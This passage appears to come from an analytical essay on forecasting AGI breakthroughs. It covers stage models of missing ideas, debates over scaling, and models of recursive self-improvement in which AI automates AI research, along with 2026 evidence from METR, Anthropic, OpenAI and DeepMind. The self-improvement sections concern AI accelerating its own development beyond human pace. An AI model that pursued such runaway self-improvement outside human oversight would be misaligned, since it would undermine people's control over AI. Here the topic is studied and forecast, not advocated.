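Hassabis also considers world models essential, so the two men partly agree on what is missing. But Hassabis thinks DeepMind's video generator is already a step towards one, and he told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models (general-purpose models such as LLMs) would be a key component of AGI. The only question he leaves open is whether AGI will need other components too.

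According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Marcus has long argued for adding explicit symbols and rules. Hassabis is also interested in such hybrids, and counts DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as one.

Ilya Sutskever has changed his position the most. He helped build AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and was one of the best-known advocates of scaling. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had given way to an age of research, because models generalise much worse than people do. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

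Steven Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs to scale to superintelligence either. He thinks they lack a way of learning that is closer to the brain's and has a fairly simple core nobody has found yet. In the interview with Wiblin, Toby Ord says much depends on whether AI research consists mostly of small improvements or also needs rare creative ideas, such as the original idea of learning with networks of simple units, but he doesn't list any that are missing.

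Byrnes expects one big idea, Hassabis one or two, and the others give no number. None of them explains how long a missing idea should take to find, which a forecaster also needs to know.

### Adding up the waits

In a stage model, AGI (or any other goal) needs several breakthroughs, and each has its own random wait. The simplest version has k breakthroughs that must come one after another, each with an exponential wait with the same mean, m. The mean total wait is k × m. The variance of a single exponential wait is m², and the variances of independent waits add up, so the variance of the total is k × m². The standard deviation is the square root of that:

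relative spread = standard deviation ÷ mean = (√k × m) ÷ (k × m) = 1/√k

Here are three ways to get a mean wait of 15 years.

| Breakthroughs needed | Mean wait for each | Standard deviation of the total | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years | 15 years | 1.6 to 34.5 years |
| 3 | 5 years | 8.7 years | 5.5 to 27 years |
| 30 | 6 months | 2.7 years | 11.6 to 18.6 years |

If one big breakthrough is missing, the arrival rate stays at 6.7% a year however long the wait has been. If thirty small ones are missing, the chance of the last one arriving is only about one in a million per year after five years, but about 30% per year after fifteen. The chance rises with the wait, much as it does in a pregnancy, even though each idea arrives at random.

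The random-arrival and maturation views can therefore both be right about the same process. Suppose historians record only the last of the thirty ideas, because only that one made headlines. They will see a long period in which success was impossible, followed by a few years in which it became very likely, and may reasonably conclude that the breakthrough came when the field was ready for it. If the field instead depends on one or two large leaps, few ideas have to accumulate first, and the date will look random.

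If the stage model is right and people can see the stages, the forecast wait for AGI should stay constant between breakthroughs and drop at each one. In the three-stage case, the expected remaining wait is still 15 years after five years without a breakthrough, because each wait is memoryless. When someone finds the first idea, it drops immediately to ten years.

The 1/√k formula assumes that the stages are equal and independent. If one idea takes 11 years on average and two others take two years each, the mean is still 15 years, but the standard deviation is 11.4 years, compared with 8.7 years for three equal stages. A shared cause of delay would make the formula even less accurate. For example, if funding collapsed, all thirty small ideas would take longer, so the delays would no longer average out.

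### Searches that run at the same time

Researchers don't have to finish one idea before starting on the next. If three groups each search for a different missing idea, with a mean wait of five years each, the first success comes after 5/3 years on average, because any of the three will do. The next takes another 5/2 years and the last another 5:

5/3 + 5/2 + 5 ≈ 9.2 years

That is nearly six years less than the same three searches would take in sequence, and the 80% interval is about 3 to 17 years. Thirty searches averaging half a year each would finish in two years on average if they could all run at once. If AGI needed any one of the three ideas rather than all of them, the mean wait would be less than two years.

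How much of this applies to AI depends on whether one idea needs another. Sometimes it clearly does. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning needed better base models. It seems to have worked poorly before about 2023 because the models of the time made too many mistakes per step and seldom reached a correct answer, so there was little for the training to reward. But nobody has shown, for example, that continual learning needs better memory first, and laboratories can work on both at once.

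The stage model can also be used to check the dates people give. Suppose that AGI needs two more breakthroughs and that each takes seven years on average, the gap between deep learning and the transformer in Alexander's list. The chance that both arrive within two and a half years is about 5% if one must follow the other and 9% if people search for them in parallel. Hassabis's October forecast is hard to reach under these assumptions. He may know of promising work inside DeepMind, or expect ideas to come faster than they used to. His 50/50 odds that no new idea is needed would also make the forecast easier to reach, but only if AGI is almost certain to arrive within that time when no new idea is needed.

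### Counting past insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to forecast from a count by building an interactive model of AI timelines. The model assumes that AI progresses as people accumulate insights, meaning advances in understanding that let systems do more with the same resources. The group wanted to separate these insights from the effects of growing computing power, and it counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM. To get a date from such a count, one needs the rate at which people have found insights so far and an estimate of the share of necessary insights they already have.

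Not knowing the total number of insights needed matters more than luck in when they arrive, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers have found 100 insights in 80 years, or 1.25 a year. If those are 80% of what AGI needs, 25 remain, which will take about 20 years, with a standard deviation of four. If they are only half, 100 remain, which will take about 80 years, with a standard deviation of eight. Luck accounts for very little of the uncertainty because there are so many small steps.

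This method gives people a definite list to argue about. But the list contains only ideas that researchers have already found, and they can infer very little from its length about how many are still missing. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a couple of insights can matter more than all the rest, so progress could be very uneven even if the number of insights grew steadily.

### When nobody knows how many steps remain

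Davidson tested whether requiring several steps would change his forecast, which treats AGI as a single goal with a constant but unknown chance of success each year. In one version, AGI needs several independent achievements, which could be abilities or breakthroughs, in any order. Each has its own first-trial probability, and the chance of having AGI by a given year is the product of the chances of having each achievement by then.

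This makes success in the early years very unlikely, which is more realistic. In the simple model, AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, but Davidson finds it intuitive that the chance was higher in 1970 than in 1957. For a fair comparison, he adjusted the first-trial probabilities so that the chance of AGI within the first 100 years stayed the same. The table gives the resulting chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, for four first-trial probabilities in the simple model.

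| Achievements needed | 1/3000 | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 12% |
| Two | 0.8% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 15% |

Needing more achievements usually raises the chance because the total probability for the first century is fixed, so any probability taken away from the 1950s and 1960s has to go to later decades.

Davidson also simulated a sequential version, in which the steps must come in order and researchers can complete at most one per year. This makes AGI even less likely in the early years. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI takes about 50 years to overtake the simple model's, and from then on the two chances stay within a factor of about two of each other.

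They end up so close because Davidson's isolated forecaster learns only that AGI doesn't exist yet. This is compatible with any number of remaining steps, including one. The version with two achievements is simple enough to work through. If each has a first-trial probability of about 1/100, together they give the same chance of AGI in the first century, 25%, as a single goal at 1/300. After 70 failed years, at the end of 2026, the forecaster should think as follows:

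- There is a 58% chance that exactly one achievement is still missing, in which case the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 5.6%.
- There is a 42% chance that both are missing, in which case it is only 0.3%.
- The weighted average is 3.4%, compared with 2.6% in the simple model.

The close agreement with the simple model therefore depends on not knowing whether the two achievements are missing. A forecaster who knew that both were missing would have to cut the estimate to less than a tenth of 3.4%, a much bigger change than any within a column of Davidson's table. Davidson deliberately left out such knowledge because it requires controversial claims about the state of AI research. Hassabis and LeCun make that kind of claim, and if they are right, it should affect the forecast far more than the seventy years of failure.

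Davidson also treats the steps as independent in a strong sense, so a forecaster who finds that one was easy learns nothing about the others. He calls this assumption fairly unrealistic. He also fixed the total for the first 100 years. Someone who instead fixes a low total for the first 500 years and requires 100 achievements gets a tiny chance for the coming decades. Davidson thinks it unreasonable to be confident in such a gloomy view but gives it some weight.

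Knowing that AGI needs exactly three breakthroughs narrows the forecast a good deal, but knowing only that it needs three on average may not narrow it at all. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random every five years on average, and each has a one in three chance of being the last one AGI needs. On average, AGI then needs three breakthroughs and takes 15 years, just as in the three-stage example. But the chance per year of finding the last breakthrough is always 1/5 × 1/3, or 1/15, so the wait is memoryless again and the 80% interval is back to 1.6 to 34.5 years.

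### Whether AGI needs another breakthrough

The number of missing ideas could also be zero. People who think scaling will be enough can point out that, over many years, each tenfold increase in training compute has brought fairly steady gains on a wide range of tests, and that language models have passed limits that critics predicted.

LeCun gave a famous example in 2022. When you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. He thought that no text in the world explained this, and that even a far more powerful successor to the language models of the time would never learn it. GPT-4 got it right about a year later. Reasoning is another example. In 2023 GPT-4 scored only slightly above chance on a set of science questions written for people with doctorates in the field. In autumn 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model scored about 70%, roughly as well as those experts.

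GPT-4 is better evidence for scaling than the reasoning model, because it was mainly a bigger version of what already existed. The reasoning model depended on a new kind of training, which Alexander lists as a landmark. The jump in reasoning therefore counts against the view that deep learning had stalled, but not against the view that it needed one more idea.

Hassabis was similarly surprised. According to 虎嗅网, he told an audience at MIT that he had expected language to be much harder, because he thought a system would first need a deep understanding of abstract concepts. The transformer, human feedback and a huge amount of text from the internet turned out to be enough. A list of missing ideas drawn up in 2010 would probably have included at least one that proved unnecessary, and the same could be true of the lists of 2026.

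This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that LLMs will *never* do a particular thing. It is weaker evidence that no ideas are missing, because people remember predictions that failed embarrassingly and forget the gaps that critics correctly identified and that still exist. Long-term memory was on Hassabis's list in January 2025, and continual learning was on it by December, as Bouchard (2025) notes in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*. Both were still on it in spring 2026. Most researchers in the AAAI survey also doubted that scaling current approaches would lead to AGI, though they answered before the progress of the past year and a half.

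Scaling may also have limited time to succeed. Ord points out in the Wiblin interview that some of the past growth in compute came from companies spending more and moving existing chip production to AI, neither of which can go on forever. Another year of books and scientific papers also adds little to the text models have already learned from.

### Whether a new paradigm would mean a delay

Alexander argues that AGI could still come soon even if sceptics about LLMs are right. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he treats the landmark discoveries as a family tree and asks how far back AGI would branch off from today's chatbots. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun also expects it to use deep learning, so he wants to go back only as far as the transformer. Alexander's estimate of waiting times gives an idea as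 big as the transformer a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

The new idea might also have an effect sooner than the transformer did, because companies have already built the data centres. If somebody found a better paradigm in 2030, a leading laboratory could soon use it to train a model the size of a human brain. Alexander concludes that extrapolating from current LLMs may give roughly the right date for AGI even if LLMs never become AGI.

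This is a strong reply to anyone who goes straight from "we need a new paradigm" to "AGI is many decades away". But it works best if the new method can use the same chips and data as the old one. A system that learns from video and industrial sensors would need different data, which might take years to collect.

Alexander's claim that laboratories would need only a few months to get past a stall is more doubtful, because it requires one of the existing proposals to work. Laboratories are already pursuing these proposals. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind pursues both scaling and new architectures "with maximum force", and LeCun's company has raised over $1 billion. So far nothing has replaced the transformer at the frontier. These ideas may need far more compute before they show an advantage, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, or none of them may be the right one.

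Ord objects mainly to the extrapolation itself, because nobody knows how many layers of ability lie beyond the current benchmarks. Even if the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps growing exactly on trend, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI.

He illustrates this with mathematics. Until the 20th century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation, which machines then took over. From about 1980, computers also took over much of the manipulation of algebraic expressions. Now AI can prove difficult theorems. Each time, there was more to mathematics than what machines could do. Ord thinks the remaining work includes choosing which questions are interesting and, at a higher level, inventing new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. In the July interview, he said he thought AI had shown no sign of being able to do this, though he didn't rule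 out that it soon would.

The proofs of autumn 2026 don't refute Ord, since a person posed the Riemann hypothesis. But they should make people more cautious about treating the next layer as a barrier. People can use the idea that there is always another layer to explain away any amount of progress, unless they specify in advance what the last layer would look like.

### What would settle it

The cleanest evidence will be available only after AGI is built. Researchers could then take a system that counts as AGI by some agreed definition, remove the ideas found after 2026, and measure how much more compute it takes to reach the same level without them. Gundlach and colleagues did this on a small scale for the transformer. Scaling was enough if the older methods catch up with two or three times the compute, but AGI needed a breakthrough if they take a thousand times as much or never catch up.

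Until then, researchers can check individual gaps, and consistency is the easiest to check. They could train several models in the same way with increasing amounts of compute, and count how often those that solve very hard problems fail at easy ones. A steady fall in the failure rate as compute grows would suggest that no new idea is needed, while a flat rate would suggest that one is. For continual learning, they could give a model an unfamiliar job for six months and see whether it improves as much as a new employee would.

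Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" of originality. As Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* describes it, researchers would train a model only on knowledge from before about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would largely answer the charge that AI can only solve problems that people have set. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from. A model could therefore fail for lack of data even if no conceptual breakthrough were missing.

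Ord's deadline for scaling, the early or middle 2030s, is a fair test only if compute keeps growing until then. If a shortage of chips or money ended that growth in 2029, the absence of AGI in 2035 would not settle whether continued scaling would have worked.

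## The view that AI will raise the rate at which ideas arrive

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one. In today's more gradual version of the argument, AI writes code and runs experiments for human researchers, the research produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up the next round. If this feedback is strong enough, each advance makes the next one come sooner. Past gaps between breakthroughs, such as the seven years between deep learning and the transformer, would then overstate future gaps, because people made those breakthroughs without such help.

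The earlier example of a 15-year mean wait shows how much this could matter. Suppose the arrival rate starts at the same 1/15 per year but doubles every two years, because AI does more and more of the research. The survival curve becomes:

S(t) = exp(−0.192 × (2^(t/2) − 1))

| Arrival rate | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1/15 per year | 1.6 years | 10.4 years | 34.5 years |
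| Starts at 1/15 and doubles every two years | 1.3 years | 4.4 years | 7.4 years |

The early end of the forecast hardly changes, but the long tail disappears. The wait is also no longer memoryless, because the rate rises over time, reaching about 38% a year after five years without a breakthrough. The two-year doubling time is invented, though, and the argument depends on whether the rate will really grow about that fast.

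### Ideas that speed up the search for ideas

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) combines this feedback with random arrivals. It starts from a formula in a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues on what might happen if AI automated AI research, and builds its model in four steps.

1. Let A be the quality of AI software. Doubling the research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. Doubling A makes further proportional gains harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β.
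2. Once AI does all the research, the effort grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace by 2^ε, where ε = λ − β.
3. Ideas arrive at random. The wait for the next one is exponential, with an arrival rate proportional to A^ε.
4. Each idea multiplies A by 1 + h, where h is the size of the improvement. It therefore multiplies the arrival rate by (1 + h)^ε, and the next wait is shorter on average by the same factor.

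For illustration, Li and colleagues use the working paper's central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give ε = 0.39. When the software doubles in quality, the extra research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2.64 and the greater difficulty divides it by 2.01, so progress becomes 1.31 times as fast. If every idea doubles A and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. Even an endless series of such ideas would take only 19 months on average.

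Runaway growth of this kind happens if and only if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, meaning that the returns to research effort outpace the rising difficulty of ideas. With the central estimates, r is about 1.39. If r is 1, every doubling takes 4.5 months on average, so progress is exponential at a constant rate. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the work. Li and colleagues prove that randomness doesn't change this threshold, whether the ideas are large, small or mixed.

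Software quality becomes infinite after 19 months in this calculation, and Chan and colleagues treat that point as the place where the formula stops working. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1. In 1960 three researchers fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, which shows the problem with taking such dates literally.

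Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it, however short, also prevents infinite growth in finite time. Such delays exist in practice because training runs take months. Progress could still be extraordinarily fast. With a three-month delay and the same r, the number of doublings achieved so far would eventually double about every six months.

### The date as a distribution

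Chan and colleagues' formula gives a single date. If ideas arrive at random, there is instead a range of possible dates, and its width depends on how large the ideas are.

| Improvement from each idea | Mean time to runaway growth | Range that holds 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
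| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

As in the stage model, the total time is fairly regular when it consists of many small steps, but not when it consists of a few large ones. Conceptual breakthroughs are large steps, so they belong near the bottom of the table, where feedback also helps least at the start. If each idea is a tenfold step, the first takes about 15 of the 25 months, and the model's rate doesn't rise until it arrives. In practice, AI can also improve between breakthroughs through scaling and engineering, so the rate might rise before the first one arrives.

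As the date approaches, the uncertainty about it shrinks in months but not relative to the expected time remaining. If each idea doubles A, the standard deviation is always 37% of that time, which is seven months out of 19 at the start and about three months out of eight and a half after three ideas. Li and colleagues prove this for a forecaster who knows r and everything else about the process. It holds because each new idea makes the same random process run faster and changes nothing else.

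Forecasters don't know r, and that uncertainty matters more than the randomness of arrivals. One estimate that Li and colleagues quote has a 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09. A distribution that matches this interval gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. Even if r is above 1 and AI already does all the research, there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The distribution of waits has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite, because r could be barely above 1, in which case the process speeds up extremely slowly.

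### How many ideas it takes to notice

Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could tell that the rate was rising. Their observer sees every idea and the time it arrived, and must decide whether the arrival rate has stayed constant or has grown by a known proportion with each idea since the record began. For small improvements, the number of ideas needed is approximately:

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

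Here ℓ is the amount that each idea adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate, and z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. If the observer may miss a real acceleration 5% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, z is 1.645. For ideas that each improve AI by 10%, with ε = 0.39:

- ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1.1) = 0.0372
- (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) = 3.19
- 0.0372^(−2/3) = 8.98
- n = 3.19 × 8.98, or about 29 ideas

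By exact calculation, the observer needs 30 ideas to decide. The thirtieth arrives after 11.4 months on average, when about five and a half months remain. If each idea doubles A, nine are enough, but fewer than two months remain by then. If each idea raises A by 1%, the observer needs 130 but can decide after less than seven months, when ten remain.

This observer's task is unrealistically easy. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that not knowing the initial rate would raise the number of ideas by about 59%. For 10% ideas, that means about 45 ideas, leaving roughly three months. A real observer would also have to decide which manuscripts and model releases count as ideas.

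Li and colleagues warn that all these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. No one can directly measure the size of an idea, and the model leaves out shortages of compute and data. They also note that nothing they cite establishes that r is above 1 in actual AI research. The model is most useful for showing that feedback doesn't justify forecasting a precise date.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tries to model research automation in more detail. Its December 2025 model starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. The model extrapolates the growth in this time horizon to the point where AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the trend downwards if the growth of compute and other inputs slows, and upwards if AI speeds up the research or if longer tasks become progressively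 easier to master.

In the next stage, AI improves at research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. The stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, making human researchers obsolete.

After that, the outcome in the model depends on whether taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This condition is much like r being above 1. Better coding helps less and less, because the supply of compute for experiments is limited. In some simulations AI goes from this point to superintelligence in months, and in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute.

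Such dates are sensitive to assumptions about feedback. In the December revision, the model's date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Eli Lifland then set his own median at mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the model's output, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

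Thomas Kwa's simpler version of the AI Futures Model, listed in METR's *Notes*, has eight inputs and puts the automation of 99% of AI research and development at about 2032. Because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, the two models' agreement is weak confirmation. The AI Futures group has since moved its dates earlier again, in its latest update of November 2026. Within a year it had lowered and then raised its estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and each revision moved the dates by a year or more.

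### What the companies measured in 2026

The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose main findings Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates a twofold speed-up relative to March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes it mostly to AI. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important step, attributing the acceleration to AI.

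Another plausible explanation for the doubling is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment, a LessWrong user compares the companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect a fourfold speed-up somewhere, but each company had only a single doubling.

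On this account, a new method raised the rate of progress once, and feedback had little to do with it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives some support, since it dates a 90% acceleration across the industry to April 2024, before coding agents were very useful. METR's assessment still deserves more weight on Anthropic, because METR had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist hadn't. But one doubling in speed could come from either a one-time increase or a feedback loop, and a second doubling would be much better evidence of a loop.

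OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is also ambiguous. Using data from 13 models, Cotra and Denain estimated that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, began falling faster in February 2026, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. Pachocki regards progress on this measure as the key to understanding advances in AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki also thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. This is one of the few forecasts by a company scientist about ideas themselves, though it describes only a possibility.

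The loss record is a poor guide to whether that burst has begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed very little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Anyone who watched only the loss would have missed reasoning, the last landmark in Alexander's table. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

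The opposite happened in 2026, when the loss began to fall much faster but broader indexes of capability stayed on trend. METR researchers suggested in December that this gap could arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that the test set is small. Even if the bend is real, gw's explanation, that delayed scaling and two years of human research arrived together, would account for it without any feedback.

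Other companies' figures measure how much work AI does. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for each human workday, but they note that the company's compute was also growing. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks similar quantities, such as agent use, experiments and lines of code changed, and describes the agents' performance as still uneven.

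Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

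A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in those weeks or he used the phrase loosely, to mean something like AI helping with most projects. The October report deserves more weight because it compares progress over time, while Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement. The October report also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly speeding up its progress.

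### New concepts or faster engineering

None of these measurements counts conceptual breakthroughs. Companies measured code, experiments, prediction error and test scores, all of which could improve a lot through better engineering alone. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa also argues that individual Anthropic researchers are probably more than twice as productive with coding agents, because they merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. They could be that productive even if none of the extra code contained a new idea.

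Ordinary improvements can be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every pairing of one year's published training recipe with one year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the work on data consists of collecting, extracting and filtering text, and AI agents could plausibly do more of it without inventing anything. But the earliest recipes and data they tested came two years after the transformer, and the experiment covered only pretraining, so it can't show how much a rare big idea helps.

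The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of a METR note, 77 successive records had made training 31 times as fast by April 2026, and AI agents had set four of them. The third record introduced Muon, a new method of adjusting a network's connections, which the summary calls a breakthrough. Agents have improved since April, and the contest doesn't show failed attempts, so four out of 77 is only a rough guide. The relevant ideas may also have been in a model's training data, which makes it hard to know how much an agent contributed.

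METR's November tests assessed judgement more directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the models continued to improve exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

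Designing an evaluation that experts find useful is much easier than inventing a successor to the transformer, so the models' failure at it is some evidence that they can't yet do the harder task. This failure is consistent with Anthropic's large speed-up if most research time goes into work with checkable results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. However, the tests cover only a few kinds of judgement and only models that were already public, so the companies' internal systems may do better.

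### Whether coding is the bottleneck

Ord's main objection is that AI research involves more than programming. In the interview with Wiblin, he argues that researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new architectures. As of July 2026, he thought AI systems had not demonstrated these abilities. If he is right, faster coding would speed up research until the other work took up most of the time.

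Suppose a research project takes 12 months: nine for coding and running experiments, and three for deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 3.9 months, about a third of the original time. Even if they took no time at all, the three months of thinking would remain, so research could be at most four times as fast. A company near that limit would see impressive progress for a while and then a plateau.

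Ord adds that progress could level off even if AI had every human research skill, because the remaining problems may become too complex or progress may run into fundamental limits. In Li and colleagues' terms, r would fall below 1. Ord still finds a runaway acceleration credible, so he mainly objects to treating it as the expected result.

The AI Futures Model already allows for part of this objection. It treats taste as a separate skill and limits the benefit of coding according to how much compute is available, and in some of its simulations the acceleration fizzles out. But the AI Futures Project says that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses, because no data are available for them. Anyone who shares Ord's doubts could enter a lower rate of improvement in taste and get much later dates.

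Another reply is that AI might raise the arrival rate without having good taste, by letting researchers try more ideas. If AI let each of the 1,000 research groups in the earlier example try ten times as many ideas of the same average quality, the field's mean wait for a breakthrough would fall from 15 years to a year and a half. This argument fits the random-arrival view well, and it would hold for ideas that researchers can test easily.

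The argument is weaker for ideas whose value appears only at large scale, because compute then limits the number of tests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the related problem that a method like the transformer becomes more valuable as compute grows, even without further research. Past progress would therefore exaggerate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

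Davidson concludes that this weakens the feedback argument, but probably not by much. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows only modestly between measurements, so little of the measured gain would come from scale. The guess matters because, with the central estimates that Li and colleagues use, r would fall to 1 if the returns to research effort were really 28% lower. Davidson asks the companies to publish the data needed to check his guess.

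METR's failure to find a bottleneck at Anthropic is the most direct reply to Ord, although much of the evidence for it is secret. It shows that more coding could still help as of October 2026, but not that AI can supply the rare ideas Ord has in mind. The failed evaluation designs suggest that public models still lack some of the judgement needed for such ideas. AI's proofs of famous conjectures make it harder to dismiss the possibility that AI could supply them, even though people had posed those problems.

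Forecasters who accept the speed-up can therefore still disagree about whether it applies to concepts. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the two rows of the first table in this section, a constant rate and a rate that doubles every two years. The median wait is then about five and a half years, not much longer than if the doubling were certain. But the date by which the breakthrough has a 90% chance of arriving is about 24 years away, because the chance that AI speeds up only the engineering restores most of the long tail.

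## The view that the date of a new idea cannot be forecast

The fifth view is that forecasters cannot date a new idea from any of the things the other four views rely on: past waits, growth in compute, a list of missing ideas, or the help that AI gives to research. The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who used it against Marxists and others who claimed to know where history was heading.

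### Popper's argument

Popper's core argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), as the online magazine Mises Wire restates it, is that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge influences it and nobody can predict that growth by rational methods.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. Suppose that in 2016 somebody had predicted the transformer in full, as a network that drops step-by-step processing and relies on attention alone. That person would have invented the transformer by predicting it. Popper thought the same was true of machines, because a computer calculating its own future results would not finish until those results were no longer in the future.

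This argument is convincing about the content of an idea, but it doesn't rule out forecasting the date. Bergal's survival curve gives an open conjecture about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in a given year, and that estimate doesn't require knowing any of the proof. Someone could even know the exact date without knowing how the idea works, if a friend at a laboratory mentioned that a new training method would come out on Tuesday. Popper himself accepted some social forecasting, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under given conditions.

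Many forecasts about AI specify what an idea will do but not how. People can describe continual learning well enough to recognise it, so they can give it a probability. Popper's argument is stronger where nobody can describe the problem yet. In 1890 nobody could have asked when physicists would explain radioactivity, because nobody had discovered it. At most, a forecaster could have guessed how often discoveries that surprising occur in physics.

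Popper gives a good reason to expect forecasts to cover a wide range of dates, but he doesn't show that forecasting is impossible. Someone who doesn't yet know what the new idea will be can't judge how hard the remaining steps are, and has to estimate the date from indirect evidence.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the Wright brothers

People who doubt that anyone can predict when a new idea will arrive usually rely more on history than on logic, and they often cite the same two stories.

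In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, lectured to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the report and thought Rutherford must be wrong. While waiting to cross a London street, it occurred to him that if a neutron that hit an atom released two more neutrons, and each of those hit another atom, the reaction would keep growing by itself.

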